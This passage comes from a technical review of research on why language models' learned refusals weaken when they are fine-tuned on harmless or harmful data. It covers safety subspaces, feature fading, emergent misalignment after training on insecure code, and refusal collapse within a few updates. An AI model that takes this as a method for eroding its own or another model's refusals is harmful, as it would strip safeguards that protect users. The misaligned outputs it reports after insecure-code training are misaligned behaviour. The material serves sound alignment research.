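| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% / 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.15 |

In every model, the candidate half preserved more of both the maths improvement and the increase in harmfulness than the random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. Any change to the weights in these directions appears to have a large effect on behaviour.

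The candidate subspaces may matter somewhat more for harmfulness than for maths, though they clearly don't belong to safety alone. On average across the five models, the candidate half preserved about 54% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 30% for the random half. For the improvement in maths, the figures were about 47% and 35%. These percentages are rough because the published accuracies are rounded, and the two scales are hard to compare.

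In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace to see whether harmfulness would fall while the maths improvement remained. Both fell. Compared with removing random directions, removing the candidate directions reduced maths accuracy more sharply and harmfulness at a similar rate. Blocking changes along these directions would therefore make a model safer mainly by preventing it from learning.

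### Looking for a safety subspace elsewhere

A safety subspace could also lie outside the candidates, so Ponkshe and colleagues directly compared the main directions of different updates. Their measure of overlap is 0 if two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the larger. Harmful fine-tuning undoes some of what safety training does. If both worked through a subspace specific to safety, their updates should overlap more with each other than with the maths update.

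Every pair of updates overlapped more than random directions would, but safety and harmful fine-tuning, the pair expected to overlap most, never had the largest overlap. When the researchers used the developers' post-training as the safety update, maths and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. This could partly be because those two fine-tuning runs used the same short procedure, while the developers' post-training was much longer and covered many other abilities. But when the researchers did the safety training themselves, safety and maths overlapped most, which is harder to explain this way.

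That second comparison is weak for a different reason, as the researchers' own safety training didn't make the models very safe. Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's version scored 1.74. An update that teaches little refusal is weak evidence about whether a refusal subspace exists. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the tests on a Llama model trained on preference pairs and when they tested individual layers of the smallest Qwen model. In checks on two Qwen models, general knowledge and refusals of harmless requests stayed stable, so neither a general loss of ability nor a habit of refusing everything explains the results.

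Finally, they compared activations on maths problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths problems. This does not rule out a refusal direction, because the test compared the directions that account for most of the variation in activations, and a refusal direction could account for very little of it and still control whether the model refuses. The researchers also took the activations from the last token of the model's response, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt.

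### How both findings can be true

A direction in the activations can control refusal even if no part of the weights is responsible for safety alone. Suppose r is the refusal direction and a weight matrix W turns its input x into the output Wx, which it adds to the model's activations. The matrix's contribution to refusal is r · Wx. If later training changes W by Δ and x by δ, the new contribution is

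r · (W + Δ)(x + δ)

Developers could prevent Δ from changing anything along r. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, this would remove only one of the 4,096 directions in which the matrix's output can change, so it would barely limit learning. But the contribution would still change by r · Wδ, because the new training also alters the earlier layers that produce the input. To protect refusal completely, developers would have to protect everything that helps produce x on harmful requests. This includes features for chemistry, code and the user's intentions, many of which new skills also need.

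Ponkshe and colleagues reconcile their results with earlier work in a similar way. A fixed model has directions along which refusal is very sensitive, but this doesn't imply that safety has a subspace of its own that survives further training. Their tests don't rule out a very small safety subspace, because even their smallest candidates contained about 40 directions in a matrix with 4,096 available. At that size, the candidates differed only slightly from the random controls. They also considered only linear subspaces and only harmful answers, so they didn't test whether honesty has a subspace of its own.

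These findings strengthen one part of the argument for crowding out, but refusal seems to need so few directions that a lack of total room is unlikely to be the problem. Even a five-dimensional cone uses only about 0.1% of the dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional layer. Features for recognising many types of harm would need more, but a model can also use many of them for ordinary tasks. For example, a chemistry feature that helps a model answer exam questions remains useful even when the training data contains no harmful requests.

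If refusal shares weights and features with other abilities, it is more plausible that new skills affect safety, because learning them changes those weights and features. Developers can't reserve the shared weights for safety without limiting what the model can learn. But an effect on safety wouldn't necessarily be crowding out, because a change in shared weights could just as well cause readout misalignment or strengthen the push towards answering.

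## What learning new tasks does to features already stored

To distinguish crowding out from readout misalignment or a stronger tendency to answer, researchers have to track a feature while a network learns something else. They have done this mostly in small networks, where they know the features in advance or there are few enough to track. These experiments test whether new skills compete with old features for space and give some idea of which features are most at risk.

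### What pushes a stored feature during a new task

Masip and colleagues call their simple model of forgetting the feature-reader model. In it, a readout makes a prediction by measuring how far the activations extend along a direction v. If feature i has strength fᵢ on an input and its arrow is wᵢ, the prediction is

ŷ = v · Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

The network learns task A and then task B, with a new readout for task B. Training adjusts the arrows and the readout together to bring the prediction ŷ closer to the correct answer y. In a slightly simplified form, the average change in feature i's arrow at each step is

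Δwᵢ = −η E[(ŷ − y)fᵢ] v

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and E is an average over task B's data. The arrow can move only along the readout's direction, and only if the feature is active on inputs where the prediction is wrong. So training on task B doesn't move the arrows of features that task B never activates.

Features that are active during task B but don't help with it are at risk. Suppose task B is answering chemistry questions, and a harm-recognition feature responds to some of them but doesn't help predict the answers. Its arrow and the readout both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, so the feature adds 0.5 to the prediction when its strength is 1. If the rest of the prediction is correct, this 0.5 is an error. Training removes it partly by turning the readout away and partly by pushing the arrow in the direction opposite the readout. If only the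 arrow moved, it would end up perpendicular to the readout with a length of about 0.87. Nothing in the chemistry data would restore the lost length or keep other useless features out of the remaining directions.

The formula suggests that the damage should be greatest when task B uses an old feature in the opposite way to task A, because the errors are then largest. Masip and colleagues tested this by training a network with 80 features in 20 dimensions on five tasks in a row. When all the tasks activated the same features, the network lost 36% of its earlier performance if the old features were useless to the new tasks, 33% if the features had opposite roles in different tasks, and 21% if they kept the same role. When each task activated its own features, the network forgot almost nothing.

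Some of this forgetting involved no loss of capacity. When features kept the same role, later tasks made them stronger and the old readouts misread them, but newly trained readouts worked almost as well as before. When features had opposite roles, even new readouts lost 16%, although the features' capacity had gone up. The researchers think interference from different features had cancelled out before the new tasks but no longer did afterwards.

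All three cases can occur in a language model. A harm feature is useless for answering ordinary chemistry questions, takes on the opposite role when the model learns to answer borderline requests it used to refuse, and keeps its role when the training data includes refusals of harmful requests.

Language models also use the same outputs for every task. Masip and colleagues show that if the old outputs are never correct in the new data, this adds another push that weakens the features predicting them. Under language models' usual loss function, the push is proportional to the probability the model gives to the old output. If a model has a 10% chance of refusing a harmless question about killing a computer process, training it to answer that question pushes against refusal far more than training on a maths problem it would almost never refuse. This would happen in a layer of any width, so it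 is a change in what training rewards and not crowding out.

### Readouts, depth and weight decay

A useless feature can avoid the pressure from a single readout by being perpendicular to it. If there are p readouts in different directions, the feature has to be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only m − p of the layer's m dimensions. For example, five readouts in a 20-dimensional layer leave 15 dimensions. A feature vector in a random direction would lose a quarter of its squared length on average if it lost everything outside those 15. In the simulations, adding readouts increased both overlap and fading when tasks shared features.

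Like crowding out, this mechanism predicts more damage when new tasks read more quantities from a layer, and less when the layer is wider. But the formula doesn't apply directly to language models, which have far more readouts than dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, a single MLP has about 14,000 neurons reading 4,096 activations, so m − p would be negative. Those neurons are nonlinear, so a weak signal may barely change their output and cause almost no error. The push on a feature also depends on the size of the error, which is small on text the model already predicts well.

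Forgetting was worse in deeper networks. When Masip and colleagues used several layers instead of one to compute the feature vectors, features that were active but useless lost nearly all their capacity. Even when each task had its own features, the network forgot some of what it had learned, apparently because the vectors had grown longer and the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly. The researchers suggest that all the earlier layers must stay coordinated to keep a feature's direction, while a change in any one of them can weaken the feature. However, they tested plain stacks of linear layers. In a transformer, each layer adds to a shared list of activations, so a feature can pass through many layers unchanged, which may make it less fragile.

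Weight decay affects features that the new task doesn't use at all. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, analysed image classifiers late in training. They found that the part of an old class's signal lying outside the directions in current use shrinks after t steps to

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

of its original size, where λ is the strength of weight decay. With their settings for one of the networks (η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001), about 90% would remain after 10,000 steps. For fine-tuning a language model, typical values are closer to η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01, which would leave 99.9%. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to explain why a short fine-tuning run weakens refusal. It could matter more in midtraining, where both values are often much higher. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a feature that the data never used would lose about a quarter of its strength in 10,000 steps.

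Weight decay also helps protect old signals by limiting how strong the new classes' signals become. Without that limit, the new signals could drown out an old one even if it hadn't weakened.

### Five image tasks in a vision transformer

Masip and colleagues also looked for these effects in a network whose features they didn't know in advance. They used a six-layer vision transformer of width 128, which processes an image as a series of patches much as a language model processes tokens. It learned to tell dogs from trucks, then cats from cars, horses from birds, frogs from deer, and finally aeroplanes from ships, with a separate readout for each pair. They trained it without weight decay and didn't reuse images from earlier pairs.

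The researchers then trained a crosscoder with 192 latents on the checkpoints from all five stages and tracked the five latents that mattered most for each pair. They ran the whole experiment four times.

Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as the network learned new ones. Overlap between the latents' arrows stayed largely stable, so it was probably not the main cause. Instead, the arrows that mattered for a pair grew while the network learned it and mostly shrank during later tasks. The latents were still active on the later images but contributed differently to the predictions, which fits the toy model's account of features at risk. Some of the most important latents for dogs and trucks seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass, which also appear in pictures of other things.

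To test whether accuracy had dropped because the old readouts were out of date, Masip and colleagues built new ones from the latents' current directions, weighting each latent by its original importance. This restored accuracy on the first pair, which shared features with the second, but helped only slightly on the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

In the two earlier layers studied, the latents gained capacity and their arrows grew longer. One feature, for flat surfaces such as floors, had faded in the last layer but was still important in a middle layer. A feature that seems to be disappearing from one layer may therefore survive in another, so measuring only one layer could exaggerate the loss.

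This is the best direct evidence for a form of crowding out, because features for old tasks weakened as features for new ones strengthened. But it doesn't show that the network was short of room. A layer with 128 dimensions could store all 25 latents, five for each of five tasks, at right angles. The network certainly had other features too, but the old ones may have faded because nothing in the new data kept them strong, rather than for lack of room. Repeating the experiment at several widths would help distinguish these explanations.

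The measurements are also uncertain. The crosscoder kept only the six strongest latents on each input, but its training also penalized the length of the arrows. Even a small penalty like this one could have exaggerated the fading through the complete shrinkage that Minder and colleagues identified. The rebuilt readouts used the same arrows and only five latents per task, so they may have missed information that a newly trained probe would have found.

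When all ten classes shared one readout, the arrows shrank less and overlap seemed to matter more. This setup is more like a language model, which uses the same output layer for everything. Masip and colleagues call their findings preliminary and haven't tested how much the results depend on the particular crosscoder.

### Old examples and pretraining

Features in language models should be better protected than those in this vision transformer, because language models start from extensive pretraining and developers often keep some safety examples in later training data. Including old examples in new training is called replay.

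Lanzillotta and colleagues tested both differences in image classifiers that learned ten tasks in sequence. After each task, they compared the network's accuracy on earlier tasks with the accuracy of a new linear probe trained on the same activations. A gap between the two is a sign of readout misalignment.

A small amount of replay kept the probes accurate. The networks' own outputs needed far more, and matched the probes' accuracy only when the researchers replayed nearly all the old data. In networks pretrained on a large image collection, the activations lost almost no information even with minimal replay. The researchers also proved that, under their model of late training, any amount of replay preserves some of the signal that separates old classes, although that signal may be weak.

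The readout does worse because a few replayed examples don't determine where the boundary between classes should go. Late in training, the activations for these examples cluster tightly, and many boundaries separate the clusters perfectly. Most of these boundaries misclassify some of the old images that were not replayed.

If language models behave similarly, a small share of safety data could preserve the features for recognising harm but leave the model unreliable at refusing requests unlike those in the data, which would be readout misalignment. The comparison is loose because language models predict text instead of sorting images into fixed classes, but it gives a reason not to expect features in a pretrained model with some safety data to fade as heavily as they did in the vision transformer.

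### Weak features in crowded directions

A network can retain some features much better than others as it learns new tasks. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial data. One fixed network turned a list of 50 feature strengths into an input signal, and another assigned each list to one of 25 classes. A third network learned to predict the class from the signal. It learned one task at a time, each with a different group of features, with some replay of earlier tasks. In two versions of the experiment, the third network had to pass all its information through only nine or five dimensions.

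Because the researchers controlled the inputs, they could present each feature alone and record its arrow. They measured its strength R, which is the arrow's length, and its superposition S, which adds up the squared lengths of the other arrows along its direction. The two measures can be combined into the feature's capacity:

C = R² / (R² + S)

For example, if S is 4, a feature with strength 1 has a capacity of 0.2, and one with strength 3 has a capacity of about 0.69.

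The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts how quickly a feature gains or loses strength from its current strength, its superposition (how much it overlaps with other features) and the time since the network first encountered it. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost the most strength. Strong features lost little even when they overlapped heavily, and recently learned features were more fragile than older ones. Features with little capacity tended to lose more of it, so a small initial loss could lead to further losses.

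New tasks affected overlap less regularly. Overlap dropped briefly when a task began, then grew as the network learned. Rarer features overlapped more but also tended to have stronger arrows, which partly protected them.

The fitted equation describes a pattern but doesn't establish its cause. The main pattern held across runs, although the equation's exact terms varied. The researchers also made all the features in a network equally rare, so they didn't test a rare feature surrounded by common ones, as many safety features are. They measured changes in the features' strength but didn't check whether weaker features led to more mistakes.

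### Which group safety features belong to

Nobody appears to have measured both the strength and the overlap of safety features while a language model learns new skills, but earlier findings allow some guesses. The main refusal direction is probably strong, since Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off with it. It may still be fragile, because it is learned late and from little data, and recently learned features were fragile in the artificial networks. Much of its overlap may be harmless, because the directions for different kinds of refusal overlap with one another and all lead to refusals.

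Models learn most of their features for recognising harm early, in pretraining. A general harm feature is likely to be strong and well established, while a feature for a rare danger such as nerve agents may be weaker and share its direction with features for ordinary chemistry. If safety features get crowded out, these narrow features seem most likely to go first. The model would then start answering requests about a few specialised dangers while still refusing most others, and a general safety test could easily miss the change. The direction separating true from false statements is probably at less risk of being crowded out, because it also forms in pretraining and barely changes in post-training.

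Some evidence from language models suggests that broad features last longer. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović et al., 2026) tracks SAE latents through the pretraining of two small models. In the 160-million-parameter model, 43% of the latents with the broadest activity after the first 1,000 steps survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. In the 410-million-parameter model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

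These figures probably exaggerate how often narrow features disappear. Stecher and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each checkpoint and matched latents by when they were active. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a rarely active latent in one SAE often has no match in another, even when both are trained on the same model. The study's earliest checkpoints also came from models that could barely predict text, so much of the turnover reflects early learning rather than the loss of established features. It counted a latent only if it was active on at least 0.5% of tokens, which would exclude most features for specific dangers. The results therefore reveal little about whether such features would survive in a finished model as it learned new tasks.

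### A trained refusal in a small transformer

In one informal experiment, an independent researcher trained a small transformer on an ordinary skill and a refusal, then on an unrelated task. In all three runs, accuracy on the ordinary skill fell below 90% within 20 steps. The refusal failed only after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps.

The refusal weakened long before it failed. The researcher tracked the refusal margin, which is the network's score for refusing minus its score for complying. The margin started at about 10 and fell smoothly, halving every 40 to 150 steps. The timing of the failure was more erratic, even though the runs were almost identical. When the two scores are nearly equal, a tiny difference can decide which response the network gives. When the unrelated task used a separate vocabulary, the refusal failed in only one of the three runs, but the margin still fell by about 36%.

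If this also happens in larger models, a test that only counts refusals could show no change until much of the margin is gone. Nothing in the results suggests that refusal is especially fragile, since the ordinary skill failed first. But the researcher thinks the model had learned refusal unusually deeply, which may not be true of real models.

The experiment is weak evidence for crowding out in particular. An SAE trained on the network had about 241 of its 512 latents active at once, and the researcher saw little superposition, so there is no sign that the network was short of capacity. The margin would also fall if the push towards complying grew while the refusal feature stayed the same. The experiment used one tiny network, one artificial refusal and three runs per condition, so it is mainly useful for deciding what to measure in larger models.

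### When a change spreads between close features

Overlap can also spread the effects of training when a layer has plenty of room. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, used this idea to explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. Suppose training shifts the activations by an amount α along the direction for insecure code. If dᵢ is that direction and dⱼ is the direction for a toxic feature, both of length 1, the reading of the toxic feature changes by

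Δfⱼ = α(dᵢ · dⱼ)

If the cosine between the two features' vectors is 0.2, the toxic feature rises by a fifth of the increase in the other feature. This can happen without either vector changing direction or length.

To see whether the relevant features are close enough, the researchers selected the 100 SAE latents most strongly associated with insecure code, and did the same for secure code and toxic text. They then measured how closely each code latent aligned with its nearest toxic latent. They also fine-tuned each model on each kind of code and counted the misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for. The models gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

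| Model | Cosine with toxic latents: secure / insecure code | Misaligned answers after training: secure / insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 / 0.209 | 56 / 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 / 0.173 | 16 / 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 / 0.139 | 0 / 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 / 0.303 | 11 / 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 / 0.168 | 11 / 81 |

In every model, the insecure-code latents were closer to the toxic latents than the secure-code latents were. In Gemma 2 2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 100 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.05. The secure-code latents were about that close to the toxic ones, as expected by chance, while the cosine for the insecure-code latents was about four times as high. The same pattern appeared for incorrect advice on health, careers and law.

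But closeness can't be the whole explanation. Training on secure code led to 56 misaligned answers in Gemma 2 2B, even though the latents for secure code were no closer to the toxic ones than random directions would be. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest cosine for insecure code but fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. The filtering experiment also allows other explanations. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misaligned answers, but filtering with a language model that judged only the text worked almost as well (59 misaligned answers, compared with 57). Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, because they didn't change the distance between features to see whether behaviour changed with it.

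The same arithmetic could apply to refusal, though Minegishi and colleagues didn't test this. If a feature for giving detailed instructions had a cosine of −0.1 with refusal, shifting the activations by 5 along its direction would lower the refusal reading by 0.5. A wider model would reduce this overlap only if it came from a lack of room. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure code and toxic language have similar directions because the two often occur together in the training text, and a wider model trained on the same text could learn the same overlap.

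## Why refusal weakens after fine-tuning on harmless data

A safety-trained model can start answering harmful requests after further training on ordinary, harmless data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned both models for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories and measured the share of responses that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst of five ratings. This share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly, another general instruction set, had a slightly smaller effect on both models.

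Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning declined more than other refusals in both models and on every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training or pretraining may have covered some categories less thoroughly. We might also expect this pattern if features for particular dangers were the first to be crowded out, but uneven coverage is a simpler explanation.

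*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal in several families of open models. The size of the effect varies a lot. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests before harmless fine-tuning and 79% afterwards, a difference that could be noise. Its answers to questions about self-interest and human oversight barely changed.

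Fine-tuning on harmless data may crowd out the features behind refusal, because the data contains nothing to refuse. But every example trains the model to answer, so refusal could also weaken because the model's tendency to answer has grown stronger.

### Short and long training runs

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA. They tested the models on the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues and on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question.

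| Model and method | Harmful compliance: before → 100 examples → 5,000 examples | General knowledge: before → 100 examples → 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% → 75.4% → 71.2% | 68.6% → 55.0% → 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% → 2.4% → 44.8% | 68.6% → 68.2% → 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% → 63.6% → 57.9% | 74.3% → 69.7% → 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% → 4.5% → 9.1% | 74.3% → 74.2% → 71.7% |

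Full fine-tuning weakened refusal very quickly. The run with 100 examples changed the weights only 25 times, since the researchers went through the data five times in batches of 20. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss. After Guo and colleagues trained Llama on a further 256 refusals, it answered none of the harmful requests, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised its harmful compliance rate to 85.7%. With about 10,000 further refusals, the rate still rose from zero to 59.6%. For a version that had learned to refuse from preference pairs, it rose from zero to 67%.

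The paper describes the result as asymmetric, with refusal collapsing while general abilities decline only mildly. Llama's scores under full fine-tuning don't fit this description well. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so a fall from 68.6% to 55.0% removes almost a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and a fall to 28.0% removes nearly all of it. Training on 5,000 everyday instructions shouldn't require losing that much, so this training was probably much harsher than necessary.

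Other runs are better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen's knowledge score fell by less than five points, while its harmful compliance rate rose by 56 points. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama's general knowledge score fell by about three points, but its harmful compliance rate rose to 44.8%.

Part of this difference could come from how refusal and general knowledge work. A model refuses when its tendency to refuse outweighs its tendency to answer, so a single shift towards answering can make it comply with every harmful request. No comparable shift would make a model choose the wrong answer to every question about history, chemistry and law. Refusal could therefore collapse before general knowledge even if training had disturbed both equally.

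### Signs that the refusal signal survives

Guo and colleagues argue that the model still represents harm after harmless fine-tuning, but that this representation no longer properly affects the output. They base this on three tests of the Llama model with about 10,000 further refusals, before and after it trained on 100 Alpaca examples.

In the first test, they applied the readout that normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token scores to the activations after every layer. At the position where the response begins, they compared the highest score among tokens that start a refusal with the highest among tokens that start a compliant answer. In the original model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and stayed higher.

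We would expect this result if another response outweighed the safety signal. If new features had crowded out refusal, the refusal score should not have grown. However, the test assumes that earlier layers represent upcoming words in the same directions as the last layer, which may not hold. It also measures the tendency to begin a refusal, not whether the features for recognising harm kept their capacity.

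The second test was activation patching. The researchers ran the same harmful prompt through both models, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original model's, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They again did this at the position where the response begins. Patching later layers restored more of the lost gap between the refusal and compliance scores, and patching the last layer restored 96.9% of it.

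Replacing the last layer's activations nearly replaces the model's answer, because only the final readout comes after that layer. The measured effect would have been close to 100% wherever the damage was, so it doesn't support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the last layer is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative because they suggest that the fine-tuned model's later layers no longer turn the original activations into a refusal. But the patch covered only one position, and later layers also use attention to draw information from the rest of the prompt, which still came from the fine-tuned model. A better test would feed the output of the fine-tuned model's early layers into the original model's late layers. If refusals returned, the fine-tuned early layers would have to still contain the information that the original late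 layers use to produce a refusal.

### What the curvature measure shows

The third test measured curvature, or how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. If Δ is a small change to the weights, the resulting change in the model's refusals is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here F is the Fisher matrix, which the researchers estimated from gradients that measure how quickly the log-probability of a refusal changes as each weight changes. Moving the weights a distance α along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ changes refusals by about ½λα². Guo and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness.

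Sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions, with the largest eigenvalue making up 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27%. Safety training had lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in the last layer's MLP output matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals continued to fall.

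The researchers treat the rise in last-layer sharpness as the damage that breaks the route to refusal. But the lost refusals could instead cause the rise, because the gradient of a log-probability grows as the probability falls. In a simple choice between refusing and answering, the gradient with respect to the refusal score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 99% to 50%, the gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.5. The Fisher matrix uses squared gradients, so this change alone would raise sharpness 2,500-fold. Any training that made refusals less likely would therefore tend to increase sharpness. The science questions don't rule this out, because the model still answered most of them correctly.

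This account also doesn't explain why 25 updates were enough to remove most refusals, since sharpness was low when the harmless training began. Sharpness may still play some part. A training method that favours less sensitive weights reduced harmful compliance after 100 examples from 63.6% to 32.7% in the standard Qwen model, though only from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also uses curvature but reports that fine-tuned models keep the overall shape of their loss on harmful content. It concludes that safety behaviour moves to less influential parts of the weights rather than being erased. The two accounts differ on how the geometry changes, but both imply that the model keeps much of what it needs to refuse.

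### The case for dilution

Another explanation, closer to crowding out, is that later training dilutes what safety training added. The best evidence comes from *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave copies of Llama 2 7B preference training on between 22,500 and 65,600 safety examples, then fine-tuned each copy on maths word problems. Afterwards, the model with the least safety data answered 33% of harmful requests, compared with 15% for the model with the most.

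To measure dilution, the researchers found the k main directions of the change that safety training had made to each weight matrix. They calculated what share of the change's total length lay in those directions, then did the same for the combined change from safety and maths training. The share was always lower after maths training and tended to fall furthest in the models that lost the most refusals.

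Perin and colleagues then tested whether strengthening these directions would protect refusal. Before any harmless fine-tuning, they added to the weights 1.25 times the part of the safety change that lies in its six main directions. This lowered harmful compliance from 11% to 0% after maths training, from 52% to 7% after Dolly and from 32% to 9% after Alpaca. Accuracy on the maths problems fell slightly, from 37.1% to 36.5%.

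The measured share can fall, which resembles fading, even when the safety change is intact. Suppose the safety change has a length of 1, with a part of length 0.5 in its main directions, so its share is 0.5. Adding a maths change of length 1, perpendicular to the safety change and entirely outside those directions, would increase the total length to about 1.41. The share would fall to 0.35, although the safety part was still 0.5. The measure also describes weights, which can change without any feature losing room in the activations. The directions may not be specific to safety either, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that similar ones also matter for useful learning.

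Strengthening the directions would also help under the rival explanations, because a model with a stronger push towards refusal needs a larger push towards answering before its behaviour changes. Perin and colleagues explain their method similarly, as moving the model further from the boundary between safe and unsafe weights.

More safety data didn't consistently help. A Mistral 7B model trained on 22,500 safety examples answered 12% of harmful requests after maths training, and one trained on 65,600 answered 22%. After training on Alpaca, they answered 80% and 69% respectively.

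The type of harmless data made a large difference. The Llama model with the most safety data answered 11% of harmful requests after training on maths but 52% after training on Dolly, a dataset of everyday instructions. Everyday instructions resemble harmful requests in form much more than maths problems do, so a stronger tendency to answer them should be more likely to carry over to harmful requests. It is harder to see why learning to follow everyday instructions would crowd out refusal more than learning a new mathematical skill would, although the datasets also differ in size, which may explain part of the gap.

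Adding some refusals to the harmless data reduced harmful compliance with little effect on maths accuracy. When safety examples made up 2.5% of the data, the model complied with 0% of harmful requests after training on maths or Dolly and 4% after Alpaca, and its maths accuracy was 36.3%. The model could therefore learn the maths and keep its refusals, so the two don't seem to have been competing for limited capacity.

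Safety examples sometimes only partly preserve refusal. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 of them to the Alpaca dataset before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. Harmful compliance was between 20% and 22% in all three cases, compared with 32% without them. If refusal had simply needed more weight in the training data to avoid being crowded out, 1,000 examples should have helped more than 250.

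### Gradient conflict and general drift

Another explanation is what researchers call gradient conflict. Each training example moves the model's weights in the direction that most quickly reduces its error on that example. If that direction opposes the changes made by safety training, as it may for some harmless examples, learning from them weakens refusal. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) attributes much of the damage to a minority of unusual examples.

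Leaving out the most conflicting examples does not reliably protect refusal, which suggests that a few such examples are not the whole cause. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank examples and trained Llama on the 100 that each method rated least conflicting. The standard model then complied with 52.7% of harmful requests under the first method and 66.7% under the second, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. The model trained on about 10,000 further refusals complied more often after training on the second method's examples (70.6%) than on random ones (63.4%).

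Conflicting examples can therefore make the damage worse, but removing the worst of them doesn't prevent it. All the examples may still conflict mildly with refusal, since even the lowest-ranked ones reward the model for answering. The rankings can't show this shared conflict because they only compare examples with one another.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shared effect by tracking the weights throughout training. They defined a safety direction as the change that safety training makes to the weights, and danger directions as the changes from training on harmful answers. Moving the weights along these directions made the model safer or less safe, as expected. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far the weights moved along each direction.

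During harmless training, the weights moved steadily along the danger directions, as they do in training on harmful answers, but hardly at all along the safety direction. Harmless training therefore doesn't appear to work by undoing safety training, which should have moved the weights backwards along the safety direction.

Training on harmless data and training on harmful answers could both teach the model to answer whatever the user asks. Wang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning for both, but preference training for the safety direction. Some of the movement could therefore be typical of supervised fine-tuning and have little to do with danger.

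The model's safety score also fell most after the weights had slowed down. Early in training, the weights moved quickly along the danger directions, but the score fell only from about 5 to 4. It dropped below 1 later, when they were moving more slowly. As in the small transformer, a gradual change may have caused a sudden loss of refusals once it crossed a threshold.

### Learning rate and other settings

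Refusals might also fail because the weights move too far, whatever the model is learning. How far they move depends partly on the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. Qi and colleagues observed that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the loss of refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the Dolly dataset and counted a response as harmful if it contained no standard refusal phrase. Better settings lowered harmful compliance from 16% to about 5% and slightly raised the model's score on a test of general conversation, from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10. If what the model learned from Dolly had crowded out refusal, learning it with gentler updates should have reduced refusals about as much.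 However, the conversation score is only a rough measure of what the model learned.

A comparison between datasets supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 50,000 examples from either Alpaca or Orca, another general instruction set. The conversation scores were almost identical, but harmful compliance was 18.5% after Alpaca and 0.2% after Orca. The amount of new training therefore can't explain the loss. Orca was slightly more similar to a set of safety examples, but the similarity was so low that they doubted it could fully explain the difference.

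They also added random noise to the weights. At one noise level, the model's refusals disappeared while its conversation score declined only slowly. Adding noise doesn't train the model on a new skill, so refusal can fail before other abilities even without competition from one.

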